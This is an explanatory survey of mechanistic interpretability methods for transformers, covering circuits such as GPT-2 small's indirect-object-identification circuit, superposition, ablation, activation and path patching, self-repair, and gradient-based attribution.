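# Methods for identifying circuits and representational content in neural networks

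## What circuits and representations are

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers called weights. Engineers choose the network's architecture and training procedure, but training adjusts the weights automatically, and nobody writes down how the finished network turns an input into an output. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work this out by examining the network's insides. They look for circuits, which are sets of parts that jointly perform a given task, such as completing a sentence with the right name. They also study representation, which is what the numbers inside the network stand for. Most of this research now deals with transformers, the architecture behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude.

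### The transformer as a graph

A transformer language model takes in text cut into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives every token in its vocabulary a score, or logit, as the possible next token. A fixed formula turns these scores into probabilities. Given the words "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", GPT-2 small, a 12-layer model that OpenAI released in 2019, usually predicts the correct name, "Mary". In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) ran the model on 100,000 sentences of this type, a task they called indirect object identification. The correct name scored higher than the wrong one in 99.3 percent of them. The average logit difference, the correct name's score minus the wrong name's, was 3.56. Since probabilities grow exponentially with the scores, a difference of that size makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable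 as "John".

Between the text and the scores, the model keeps one running vector of numbers for each token position, the residual stream. The vector starts as an embedding, a list of numbers that encodes the token and its position, and every layer reads from it and adds to it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the state after layer $\ell$ as a plain sum:

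$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell}\left(\text{Attn}_k + \text{MLP}_k\right)$$

Here $h_0$ is the embedding, and the other terms are the contributions of each layer's attention and MLP parts. (The formula omits a normalisation step that rescales the vector before each reading.) Layers only add to the stream, so a later layer can remove an earlier contribution only by adding its negative. After the last layer, the unembedding matrix converts the final vector into logits.

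Attention heads move information between positions. A head computes a query vector at the position it writes to, and a key vector and a value vector at each position it can read from. The better a key matches the query, the more weight that position gets. The head multiplies the weighted average of the values by an output matrix and adds the result to the stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) shows that this computation has two separable parts. The queries and keys determine which positions a head reads from, and the value and output matrices determine what it moves from them. A head at the final "to" in the example could attend to "Mary" and copy that name into the stream there, which would raise the score of "Mary" directly.

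Multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers work on each position separately. Each layer typically has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions. A neuron takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the stream, applies a nonlinear function such as ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero, and adds a fixed vector, scaled by the result, to the stream. This result is the neuron's activation on that input. Researchers also call the vector that a head or a whole layer produces an activation.

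A transformer can be described as a graph. Its nodes are components that an experimenter can isolate and change, such as heads, neurons and MLP layers. An edge connects one component's output to another's input. Because all outputs are added to a shared sum, a head in layer 2 has an edge to every component in every later layer, not only those in layer 3. An edge can enter a head through its queries, keys or values. The graph is therefore dense, and the practical difficulty is finding the few edges that matter for a particular task.

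### What it means to say that a circuit performs a task

A circuit is a subset of these components, and the connections between them, that is thought to be responsible for some behaviour. Wang and colleagues proposed one for the Mary-and-John task. It contains 26 of GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads, each working at particular token positions, and includes 1.1 percent of all head-position pairs. In outline, duplicate-token heads at the second "John" detect that the name has occurred before. S-inhibition heads (S for "subject", here John) carry that information to the end of the sentence, where it enters the queries of the name-mover heads and turns their attention away from John. The name movers still attend to Mary, so they copy that name. The remaining heads support these steps, take over from name movers that an experimenter has disabled, or make the right answer less likely.

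The claim that a circuit performs a task is partly causal. If it is true, the model should still perform the task when everything outside the circuit contributes nothing specific to the input. Wang and colleagues therefore define a circuit's output as the output of the full model after they replace each activation outside the circuit with its average over similar sentences with three unrelated names. The claim depends on the set of sentences, the measure of success, and which components are considered as candidates for the circuit. Wang and colleagues considered only attention heads and left the MLP layers running. When they disabled all the MLP layers after the first one, the model could no longer do the task. The 26 heads in the circuit therefore need the MLP layers to complete the sentence, but the study did not establish what those layers contribute.

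The other, interpretive part of the claim is that each component has a role and that the roles together form an algorithm a person can follow. Either part can fail on its own. A subgraph may reproduce the behaviour even though nobody knows what its components do, and a convincing account of the roles may cover only some of the components the model uses.

Circuits also differ in scope. Barez and colleagues distinguish finding a circuit for a capability defined by a whole dataset of prompts from tracing how the model arrived at its output on one prompt. Circuits for a capability usually have attention heads and MLP layers as nodes, whereas analyses of a single prompt usually use smaller learned units.

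### From image models to language models

Researchers looked for meaning inside neural networks long before transformers. In 1986, Geoffrey Hinton described representations spread over many units. The circuits programme began with *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), an essay by a group at OpenAI. It studied InceptionV1, an image classifier, and presented three claims as speculative. The claims were that networks consist of understandable features, which correspond to directions in the space of a layer's activations; that weights connect these features into circuits, which are also understandable; and that similar features and circuits form in different networks.

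Their clearest case was a family of neurons that respond to curved lines, each at a different angle. The weights leading into one of these neurons showed that simpler curve detectors in an earlier layer excited it if they lay along the arc and had a matching orientation, and inhibited it if their orientation was opposed. The group then used this explanation to set all the weights of a curve neuron by hand, and the result behaved much like the original. Higher up in the network, they found two mirrored pathways for dog heads facing left and right, which inhibited each other before later neurons combined them. They also found a car detector that responded to windows above wheels.

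The same approach does not quite work for transformers. In InceptionV1, a weight links a neuron to a neuron in the next layer and is the same for every image. In a transformer, attention sets up different connections for every input, and the residual stream links each layer to all later ones. Elhage and colleagues therefore rewrote the transformer's equations as a sum over separate paths from input to output. They began with toy models of at most two layers and left out MLP layers, which they had had much less success in understanding. In these models they found the induction head, which completes repeated patterns. If A was followed by B earlier in the text and A appears again, the head attends to B and raises B's score as the next token.

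In *Zoom In*, the nodes of a circuit were features that the researchers could already describe, such as a curve or a dog's snout, so finding the circuit and saying what its parts represented were nearly one job. In the name-completion circuit that Wang and colleagues identified in GPT-2 small, the nodes are attention heads. A head is included because of its effect on the output, and what its activation represents has to be worked out separately. GPT-2 small is tiny by current standards, but researchers still use the task. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) uses it because the right answer is a single token and because names, places and sentence templates vary in controlled ways. The larger goal of reverse-engineering whole networks has meanwhile lost some of its priority. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's team, which long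 pursued that goal, has shifted substantially towards work that can help with AI safety within about 18 months.

### Which parts do the work, and what they represent

Showing that a component matters to a model's behavior doesn't establish what the component represents. Wang and colleagues located four S-inhibition heads by intervening on the model. When they replaced what these heads send to the name movers' queries, the name movers attended more to the first "John" and less to "Mary". This shows that the heads matter and that they act through those queries, but not what their output represents. It might represent the name, as in "avoid John", or a position, as in "avoid the name in that position". Ordinary sentences can't distinguish these possibilities, because both pick out the first "John".

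To separate the position signal from the name signal, Wang and colleagues built sentences that kept one intact and made the other misleading. Both signals affected the name movers, and position had the larger effect. They then tested the heads that feed the S-inhibition heads. Replacing those earlier heads' activations with ones from sentences with an altered position lowered the logit difference by at least 88 percent as much as disrupting the S-inhibition heads did. Using activations from sentences with a different repeated name in the same position had less than 8 percent of that effect. So the earlier heads pass on where the repeated name stood and hardly anything about which name it was. "Position" could still mean different things, such as a place counted from the start of the sentence or just "the earlier of the two names".

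Philosophers of mind distinguish the vehicle of a representation, which is the internal state that does the representing, from its content, which is what that state represents. On a map, the printed lines are the vehicle and the territory is the content. In the example, the vehicle is the output of certain attention heads at the end of the sentence, and the content is John, or the position of John. The philosopher Iwan Williams recommended this distinction to interpretability researchers in *What the hell is a representation, anyway?* (2024), after noticing that they used the word "feature" for both. For example, *Zoom In* says that features "are connected by weights", which places them inside the network, but it also mentions "dog related features, including heads", which are parts of dogs.

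Definitions in the literature divide along the same line. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three definitions and preferred to define features as properties of the input to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron. They conceded that this definition, which makes a feature a content, was slightly circular. Barez and colleagues define a feature as a geometric structure in activation space whose activation predicts the presence of some concept and makes a causal difference to it, which makes a feature a vehicle. The second usage is more convenient because it leaves "content" free for what the feature stands for. A feature in this sense is usually a direction in activation space.

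Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) point out in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that vehicles and contents call for different research. Researchers studying contents might ask whether a language model represents facts about the world or only patterns among words, while those studying vehicles might ask whether single neurons or combinations of neurons carry those contents. Both questions depend on what makes a state represent cats rather than, say, cat-shaped things, and philosophers have several competing theories about this.

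Researchers can also start either from a network's parts or from a concept. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "reverse engineering" for dividing a network into parts and then asking what each part does. In concept-based work, researchers choose a concept and then look for the parts that seem to correspond to it. This approach can only find what someone thought to look for, and a network may well use content that people have no word for.

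### Neurons, directions and superposition

Neurons often seem to represent several unrelated things rather than one, and such neurons are called polysemantic. For example, a neuron in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars, and Olah and colleagues found nothing that these stimuli had in common. Polysemantic neurons make circuits harder to trace. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another neuron with five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible relations.

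If neurons are the wrong vehicles, directions may be better ones. According to the linear representation hypothesis, a content corresponds to a fixed direction in activation space, and the activation as a whole is approximately a weighted sum of such directions:

$$h(x) \approx \sum_i \alpha_i(x)\,\phi_i$$

Each $\phi_i$ is a feature, and $\alpha_i(x)$ is how strongly it is present on input $x$. The strength can depend nonlinearly on the input, since the hypothesis concerns only how the network stores the result. The strong version of the hypothesis applies to everything a network represents, while the weak version applies to only some of it. In word embeddings, for example, the vector for "king" minus the vector for "man" plus the vector for "woman" is close to the vector for "queen". The hypothesis also fits the architecture, since a neuron can pick out a direction in a single step by computing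 a weighted sum.

A neuron is a direction, the one along its own axis. In an MLP layer, the nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, so there is some reason to expect features to line up with these axes. The residual stream has no such special axes, because rotating the whole space and adjusting the matrices that read from it and write to it would leave the model's behavior unchanged. It therefore makes little sense to look for meaning in single coordinates of the stream.

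The superposition hypothesis adds that networks store more features than they have neurons, or more generally, than the space has dimensions. A space of $n$ dimensions has room for only $n$ directions at right angles to one another, but the number of directions that are nearly at right angles grows exponentially with $n$. Features stored in these directions interfere, so when one is active, others appear slightly active too. Elhage and colleagues showed the trade-off between storing more features and avoiding interference in a small network that had to compress five input properties into two dimensions and recover them through a ReLU. When the properties were present most of the time, the network kept the two most important ones, at right angles, and dropped the rest. When each was absent 80 percent of the time, it kept four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90 percent, it kept all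 five, arranged as a pentagon.

Packing features this tightly works only if they seldom occur together. Neighbouring directions in a regular pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so a feature at full strength registers at about 0.31 along each of its two neighbours and at about −0.81 along the other two directions. The ReLU removes the negative values, and a small negative offset added before the ReLU can cancel the 0.31. If several features are present at once, the errors add up and this correction no longer works.

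Superposition would explain polysemantic neurons, because a layer with more features than neurons cannot give each feature its own neuron. But superposition is a theory of why neurons respond to unrelated features, while polysemanticity is the observation that they do, and it can have other causes. Researchers again dispute how much superposition large models contain. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), now thinks that the field misread its standard evidence, including the cat-and-car neuron. Shone and Dunlap, in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026), found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 percent or fewer of the cases they sampled.

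## Locating components by changing activations

To find out whether a component contributes to a task, researchers change its activation while the model is running and see how the output changes. Millière and Buckner, in *Interventionist Methods for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks*, compare the simplest of these experiments to lesion studies, in which neuroscientists infer what a brain region does from what goes wrong when it is damaged. They also connect the approach to a philosophical view of causation, on which X directly causes Y if some intervention on X would change Y while everything else stays fixed. Neural networks suit such experiments unusually well because a researcher can set any activation to any value, repeat a run exactly and read every other number in the model.

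### Ablation

Ablation removes a component's contribution. Zero ablation sets the component's activation to zero, but zero has no special meaning inside a network. If a neuron's activation always lies between 5 and 6, later components may depend on it as a constant offset. Setting it to zero would then disrupt them even if the neuron carried no useful information. Wang and colleagues found that zero ablation gave noisy results in GPT-2 small.

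Wang and colleagues used mean ablation, which replaces an activation with its average over a set of reference inputs. The average preserves what these inputs share and erases what varies between them, so the choice of inputs determines what the ablation removes. Every sentence in the name-completion task repeats a name, so an average over such sentences would preserve the fact that a name is repeated. Wang and colleagues therefore averaged over sentences with three different names. They also computed a separate average for each sentence template, so that they never mixed activations at verbs with activations at nouns.

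The average of a component's activations may be a vector that the component never produces. Resample ablation avoids this by substituting the component's activation on another input. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) reports the argument that zeros and averages both take the model too far from activations it could actually have. But a single replacement can be unrepresentative, so McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, took replacements from 15 alternative prompts.

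### Activation patching

Ablation affects all the information a component carries. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of a model that completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The model's activations reflect the landmark, the fact that the sentence is in English, and the fact that it is about a location. Ablating a component may hurt the answer by disrupting any of these. Activation patching isolates one of them by using a second prompt that differs only in that respect. For example, "The Louvre is in" changes the landmark, while an Italian translation of the original prompt changes the language.

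The procedure takes three runs:

1. Run the model on the clean prompt ("The Colosseum is in") and save its activations.
2. Run it on the corrupted prompt ("The Louvre is in") and record the output.
3. Run it on the corrupted prompt again, but replace one component's activation with the saved one. Let all later layers compute as usual, and record the output.

The researcher then repeats the third run for every component of interest, such as each of GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads. This is slow in large models, so researchers often use gradients to approximate the results.

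Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, express the effect of a patch as a share of the gap between the first two runs:

$$\text{effect} = \frac{\text{LD}_\text{patched} - \text{LD}_\text{corrupted}}{\text{LD}_\text{clean} - \text{LD}_\text{corrupted}}$$

LD is the logit difference, here the logit for "Rome" minus the logit for "Paris". Suppose it is 4 on the clean prompt, −2 on the corrupted prompt and 2.5 after the patch. The effect is (2.5 + 2) / (4 + 2) = 0.75, so the patch closes three quarters of the gap. A component with no influence scores 0, and one whose patch lowers LD scores below 0. The scores of different components need not add up to 1. For example, if an early head passes information about the landmark to a later one, patching either may close most of the gap.

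The choice of measure can cause researchers to miss components. Zhang and Nanda patched GPT-2 small on the name task, where two heads make the right answer less likely. In their corrupted runs, the right name had an average probability of only 0.03, so restoring a harmful head could lower that average by at most 0.03. With probability as the measure, they missed one of the two heads. The logit difference has no such floor, but it can make damage look like partial restoration. A corrupted model usually gives the wrong answer a higher score than the right one, and a patch that merely damages the model can narrow this gap. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore recommend also looking at the two answers' scores separately.

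### Sufficiency and necessity

Putting a clean activation into a corrupted run, called denoising, tests whether the activation is sufficient to restore the behaviour. Researchers can also do the reverse, called noising, and put a corrupted activation into a clean run to test whether the clean activation is necessary to maintain the behaviour. The two tests often disagree, and Heimersheim and Nanda explain why using an example in which a component C depends on two earlier components, A and B.

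| How C depends on A and B | Restore A alone in a corrupted run | Corrupt A alone in a clean run |
|---|---|---|
| C needs both (AND) | No change, because B is still corrupted | The behaviour breaks |
| C needs only one (OR) | The behaviour returns | No change, because B is still clean |

If component C needs input from both A and B, as in an AND-like mechanism, restoring components one at a time reveals only C, whereas corrupting them one at a time reveals all three. If C needs input from only one of them, as in an OR-like mechanism, restoring reveals all three and corrupting reveals only C. Transformers contain both mechanisms. A head that relies on an earlier head's output behaves like an AND, and two heads that can do the same job behave like an OR.

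Restoring a single component can fully recover a model's behaviour even when that behaviour also depends on other components. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". One attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron responds to the combination by raising the score of "Prize". If the corrupted prompt consists of random words, restoring the neuron alone recovers the answer, because its clean activation already contains the results of the earlier steps. Restoring the head alone has no effect, because the neuron also depends on "Peace". Corrupting the head, the neuron or either word breaks the behaviour.

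Groups of components can also have effects that their members lack. When Zhang and Nanda restored several neighbouring MLP layers at once in GPT-2 XL, the peak effect was typically at least 20 percent higher than the sum of the single-layer effects. A result for a group of layers therefore does not show that the layer at its centre is important.

### Patching one path

A patched activation affects every later component that reads from it. Suppose patching head A changes the output, and a later head, B, reads from A. A may influence the output only through B, or directly while B adjusts the strength of the signal. Ordinary patching gives the same result in both cases.

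Path patching, which Wang and colleagues introduced, lets the change travel along only one route. To test whether a sending head influences the queries of a receiving head, they proceeded as follows:

1. Run the model on the original sentence and on an altered one, and save all activations.
2. Run it on the original sentence with the sender's activation from the altered sentence. Hold every other attention head at its original activation, and save the queries that the receiver would now compute.
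3. Run it on the original sentence once more, changing only the receiver's queries to the saved ones. Let everything after the receiver compute as usual, and measure the logit difference.

The same method works for a head's keys or values, or for the final logits. This version recomputes MLP layers in the second step, so a "direct" path from one head to another may still pass through MLP layers between them.

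### The indirect object identification circuit

Wang and colleagues used path patching to find the 26-head circuit for the Mary-and-John sentences. They generated the sentences from 15 templates and 100 first names, and made the altered versions by substituting three unrelated names. They first looked for heads that directly affected the logits, then for heads that affected those heads, and so on backwards through the model.

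| Class | Heads | Job | Where path patching revealed them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name movers | 3 | Attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output | Path to the logits |
| Negative name movers | 2 | Lower the score of the name they attend to | Path to the logits |
| S-inhibition heads | 4 | Turn the name movers' attention away from "John" | Name movers' queries |
| Duplicate-token heads | 3 | Signal where the repeated name stood before | S-inhibition heads' values (2) and keys (1) |
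| Induction heads | 4 | Send the same signal, using the previous-token heads | S-inhibition heads' values (2) and keys (2) |
| Previous-token heads | 2 | Copy "John" to the position of the next word | Induction heads' keys |
| Backup name movers | 8 | Mostly copy "Mary" if the name movers are missing | Path to the logits, after ablation of the name movers |

Path patching shows that a head matters and where its output goes, but Wang and colleagues needed other evidence to find out what each head did. The name movers gave "Mary" 0.59 of their attention on average. To check that these heads copy names in general, the team took the residual stream at a name's position, multiplied it by a head's value and output matrices, and converted the result into logits. For each of the three name movers, the original name was among the top five tokens more than 95 percent of the time, compared with less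 than 20 percent for an average head. With the sign reversed, the same test gave 98 percent for the negative name movers.

Some of the evidence was more indirect. Wang and colleagues approximated the joint effect of the S-inhibition heads' position and name signals with a simple formula:

$$\text{LD} \approx 2.31\,s_\text{pos} + 0.99\,s_\text{name}$$

Each $s$ is 1 if the signal is correct and −1 if it is inverted, and $s_\text{name}$ is 0 if the signal concerns an unrelated name. The formula's average error was 7 percent of the original logit difference. They also patched in activations from sentences with longer openings, which moved both occurrences of "John" by the same amount. The logit difference hardly changed, from 3.56 to 3.57, so the signal is unlikely to encode a position counted from the start of the sentence. They suspected it encodes the distance between the two occurrences.

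Wang and colleagues then evaluated the circuit as a whole by three criteria:

- **Faithfulness** compares the circuit's performance with the model's. The circuit's average logit difference was 0.46 below the full model's 3.56, which means that it retained 87 percent of the performance.
- **Completeness** requires the circuit and the model to stay similar when both lose the same heads. They did for random sets of heads and for whole classes, but a search for damaging sets found gaps of up to 3.09.
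- **Minimality** requires every head to make a difference, at least once certain others are missing. Each changed the logit difference by 1 percent or more of its original value.

The completeness result is the most serious problem. A gap of 3.09 is 87 percent of the model's logit difference, so the model must have ways of doing the task that the circuit omits, even though the circuit scored well on faithfulness. A simpler circuit without the backup and negative heads was even more faithful, with a gap of only 0.1 from the full model, but testing random sets of heads was enough to show that it was incomplete. Faithfulness scores also depend on how researchers run the ablations.

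If the model identifies the wrong name by its repetition, as the account of the circuit holds, then repeating the right name too should cause more errors. Wang and colleagues confirmed this prediction by inserting sentences such as "Mary had a good day" before the final clause. The model then preferred the wrong name 23 percent of the time, up from 0.7 percent. An extra mention of "John", the wrong name, reduced errors to 0.4 percent. Wang and colleagues acknowledged that someone could have thought of these examples without knowing the circuit.

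### What later work changed

Wang and colleagues speculated that the negative name movers lower the model's confidence, which reduces its loss when it is wrong. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) studied one of the two heads on ordinary web text and found a more general role. When earlier layers predict a word that has already appeared in the text, the head attends to that word and lowers its score. After "All's fair in love and", for example, it suppresses "love", which makes "war" more likely. When McDougall and colleagues deleted everything the head does except this, 76.9 percent of its effect on the model's predictions remained. The head opposes the right answer in the name task because that answer is a name copied from earlier in the text.

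The label "backup name mover" also reflects the narrow task in which these heads were studied. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) observed the heads moving names in the intact model on more varied text. The heads also began moving names when given the residual stream that the ordinary name movers read from, which suggests that both types of head respond to the same signal. In the name task, the ordinary name movers, which come earlier, may remove this signal before the backup heads can read it.

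### The choice of corrupted prompt

Patching can only find components that respond to the difference between the two prompts. If one prompt is "Which country does Angela Merkel lead?" and the other replaces Merkel with Joe Biden, patching can reveal components that distinguish the two politicians, but not those that determine that the answer should be a country, because they do the same thing in both runs.

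The choice of corruption can greatly change which parts of a circuit patching detects. When Zhang and Nanda corrupted the name task by replacing the second "John" with "Mary", ordinary patching detected only one of the three name movers. When they instead changed the first "John" and "Mary", almost every variant of the method detected all three. They inferred that the first corruption traces which name is the right answer or its position, while the other reveals where the model processes the names themselves. They also concluded that finding the whole circuit had required path patching and extensive manual inspection.

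The two prompts must also usually have the same number of tokens, because a patch at a given position makes sense only if that position plays the same role in both. For this reason, *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026) restricts its patching experiments to replaced and misspelled words, and leaves out corruptions that delete or insert words.

Some researchers have avoided needing a second prompt by adding random noise to the embeddings of key words. Meng and colleagues used this method in 2022 to argue that GPT-style models recall facts in their early-middle MLP layers. Zhang and Nanda repeated the experiment on GPT-2 XL and found that the peak in these layers was two to five times as high with noise as when they replaced the subject with a similar one. This may be because noise disrupts the mechanism as well as removing the information, as it apparently did in the name task. There, the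 name movers gave the right name 0.58 of their attention on clean sentences, but under noise they attended almost equally to the two names, at 0.26 and 0.21. Restoring the S-inhibition heads recovered the whole logit difference after a word replacement, but only about half of it after noise. Zhang and Nanda recommend replacing words wherever possible.

### Activations the model never produces

Even a patch from a sensible prompt can put the model into a state that no input would cause. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, illustrate this with a layer of two neurons whose natural activations fill a disc of radius $r$ around the origin. The points $(r, 0)$ and $(0, r)$ both lie on the disc's edge. Combining the first coordinate of $(r, 0)$ with the second coordinate of $(0, r)$ gives $(r, r)$, which is outside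 the disc, at a distance of $r\sqrt{2}$ from the origin. Any shape except a box aligned with the axes has some pair of points for which this happens. Replacing the whole vector avoids this problem, although the new vector may still fit badly with the activations around it.

Such a departure may be harmless. If the next layer multiplies the activation $h$ by a matrix $W$, and the patch adds a vector $v$ for which $Wv = 0$, then $W(h + v) = Wh$, so the layer's output does not change. Grant and colleagues call a departure pernicious if it activates pathways that the model does not use on natural inputs. The patched model might then give the expected answer through a mechanism that it does not normally use for the task.

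Liu and Chen (2026) tested whether researchers could detect this in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*. They planted hidden pathways in four language models that were inactive on every test prompt but could become active during an intervention. On a pronoun task, a patched activation's distance from the nearest natural one, an obvious warning sign, was worse than chance at identifying successes that depended on a planted pathway. Forcing later neurons back into their usual ranges and checking how much of the decision survived worked better, but it was much less reliable when each neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was unusual.

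Liu and Chen then applied the check to unmodified models. In GPT-2 and the Pythia models, at most 0.8 percent of successful interventions depended on neurons outside their usual range. The figure was about 30 percent in one experiment on subject–verb agreement in Qwen2.5-7B, but there they used an optimiser to find an effective intervention and barred it from using the direction that normally carries the information. Ordinary patches in small models probably seldom depend on out-of-range neurons to succeed, though the check would miss many unusual combinations of activations.

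Some studies compare the intervention with a control. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) compares interventions at two adjacent token positions. They shifted activations about equally far from normal but had very different effects on the model's stated confidence, so general disruption is unlikely to explain the difference. Given Liu and Chen's results, the comparison does not rule out a hidden pathway.

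### Self-repair

When Wang and colleagues ablated all three name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5 percent, because the backup name movers had taken over and the negative name movers had become less negative. Wang and colleagues guessed that this compensation came from dropout, a training technique that randomly disables parts of a network and so favors redundancy. McGrath and colleagues later found the same kind of compensation in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model trained without dropout, so dropout is not required, though it may have contributed in GPT-2.

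McGrath and colleagues compared two measures of a layer's importance on 1,209 factual prompts. The direct effect is what the layer's output adds to the logit of the model's top-ranked token. The total effect is how much that logit changes when they ablate the layer and recompute all later layers. For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, even though ablation should also harm later layers that rely on the missing output. After they ablated one attention layer, a later attention layer often contributed more to the logit, which they named the Hydra effect. Late MLP layers, which normally reduce the logit, also reduced it less. At middle layers, these changes together restored about 70 percent of the lost logit.

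Rushing and Nanda measured self-repair for single heads on ordinary text, defining it as the change in the correct token's logit minus the change in the head's direct effect. If a head contributes 0.5 directly and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. They found self-repair after ablating many of the later heads in several model families, but it was partial on average and varied greatly from token to token, and sometimes the model did better without the head.

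Part of this repair comes from normalisation. Before the model computes its logits, it divides the residual stream by a number proportional to the stream's length. Removing a head usually reduces that length, so the remaining contributions, including those to the right answer, become larger. Rushing and Nanda attribute perhaps 30 percent of self-repair to this. Another part comes from components that partly cancel earlier ones. If one head adds 1 to a logit and a later component responds by subtracting 0.7, removing the head also removes the subtraction, and the logit falls by only 0.3. Copy suppression works like this. In the name task, McDougall and colleagues found that the two negative heads accounted for 39 percent of the self-repair after the name movers were ablated.

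Self-repair makes ablation understate what a component does in the intact model. A major component will usually still stand out, because 30 percent of a large effect is easy to detect, but one of middling importance may be left out of the identified circuit. Measuring direct effects avoids the compensation but misses a component's effects through later components. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends combining several interventions and testing them on new prompts. Disagreement between interventions can be informative, since a head with a large direct effect and almost no total effect probably has a substitute. Rushing and Nanda point out that it is unclear whether to call such a head important or irrelevant.

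## Attribution and automatic circuit search

Running the model once for every patch is manageable for the 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small, but the model also has about 32,000 edges, and larger models have far more. Researchers therefore often estimate the effects of patches from gradients. A gradient is the rate at which the output changes as one number in the network changes, and a single backward pass computes it for every activation. Researchers first used gradients this way to explain which parts of an image or text a network had relied on.

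### Attribution to inputs

An input attribution method scores each part of the input, such as a pixel or a token, for its contribution to an output. Gradient times input, one of the simplest, multiplies each input value by the gradient of the output with respect to that value. The product estimates how much the output would fall if the value were set to zero. Since tokens are not numbers, researchers apply the method to each coordinate of a token's embedding and add up the scores.

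The estimate assumes that the output keeps changing at the same rate all the way to zero. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, gave a small counterexample:

$$f(x) = 1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - x)$$

The output rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ does, then stays at 1. At $x = 2$ the function is saturated, meaning that its gradient is zero. Gradient times input therefore assigns $x$ an attribution of zero, although the output would be 0 if $x$ were 0.

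Their alternative, integrated gradients, averages the gradient along a straight line from a baseline input $x'$ to the actual input $x$:

$$\text{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + t(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,dt$$

In the example, with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second half. The average gradient is 0.5, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives an attribution of 1, which is the whole change in the output. With integrated gradients, the attributions of all the inputs always add up to $f(x) - f(x')$, a property called completeness. In practice, researchers replace the integral with an average over a few points, which makes completeness approximate. With points at 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2, only two of the five have a gradient of 1, so the attribution is 0.8.

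The result also depends on the baseline. If the baseline is a black image, a black pixel always scores zero, even if its blackness mattered. For text, Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025) used the embedding of a blank space as the baseline in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*. They scored several methods by how much a model's prediction weakened without the tokens that each method ranked highest. On yes-or-no questions, integrated gradients scored 0.51 with Gemma-2 2B, compared with 0.09 for gradient times input. With Qwen-2.5 1.5B, integrated gradients scored 0.00 and gradient times input 0.27, so completeness evidently does not guarantee a useful ranking.

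### Randomisation tests and impossibility results

For images, researchers usually display attributions as heat maps, called saliency maps. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo and colleagues tested whether these maps depend on what the network has learned. They replaced the trained weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and in a separate test trained the network on randomly shuffled labels. Either change should alter an explanation of the network's behaviour. Maps of plain gradients changed, but maps from guided backpropagation, a variant that discards negative gradients during the backward pass, hardly changed when the upper layers were random. The guided backpropagation maps had looked convincing because they outlined the object in the picture, as a simple edge detector would. The tests can only rule a method out, since a map that changes with the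 weights may still be wrong.

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2024), by Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, proves that attribution methods that are both complete and linear, such as integrated gradients, can do no better than random guessing at predicting how a model responds to small changes in its input. A method is linear if its attributions for a sum of two models are the sums of its attributions for each model.

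Three functions show how this can happen. Each is 0 at $x = 0$ and 1 at $x = 2$, so by completeness the attribution of $x$ is always 1.

| Function | Attribution at $x = 2$, baseline 0 | Effect of a small increase in $x$ |
|---|---|---|
| $1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - x)$ | 1 | None |
| $x/2$ | 1 | The output rises |
| $2x - 3\,\text{ReLU}(x - 1)$ | 1 | The output falls |

Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka attribution*, reply that the theorem does not cover their method, which learns scores by training. Only the order of these scores matters, so they need not add up to a fixed total. The researchers add that their method optimises directly for the question at hand, as Bilodeau and colleagues had called for. A ranking trained to answer one question may not answer another. Inside a network, however, the question is often definite, namely what would happen if one activation were swapped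 for another, and researchers can check the estimates against exact patches.

### Attribution patching

Attribution patching, which Neel Nanda proposed in 2023, estimates the effect of such a swap. Let $a$ be a component's activation on the original prompt, $a'$ its activation on a second prompt, and $m$ a measure of the output such as the logit difference. Then

$$m(a') - m(a) \approx (a' - a)\cdot\frac{\partial m}{\partial a}$$

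The researcher runs the model on both prompts, saves all the activations, and runs one backward pass from $m$ on the original prompt. Multiplying each difference in activation between the prompts by the matching gradient gives an estimate for every component. This takes two forward passes and one backward pass, however many components there are (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025, *RelP*). Exact patching needs a separate run for each component. *Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues, 2026) reports that exact patching of the 1,024 heads of Llama-3.1-8B took 97 minutes on its slowest task.

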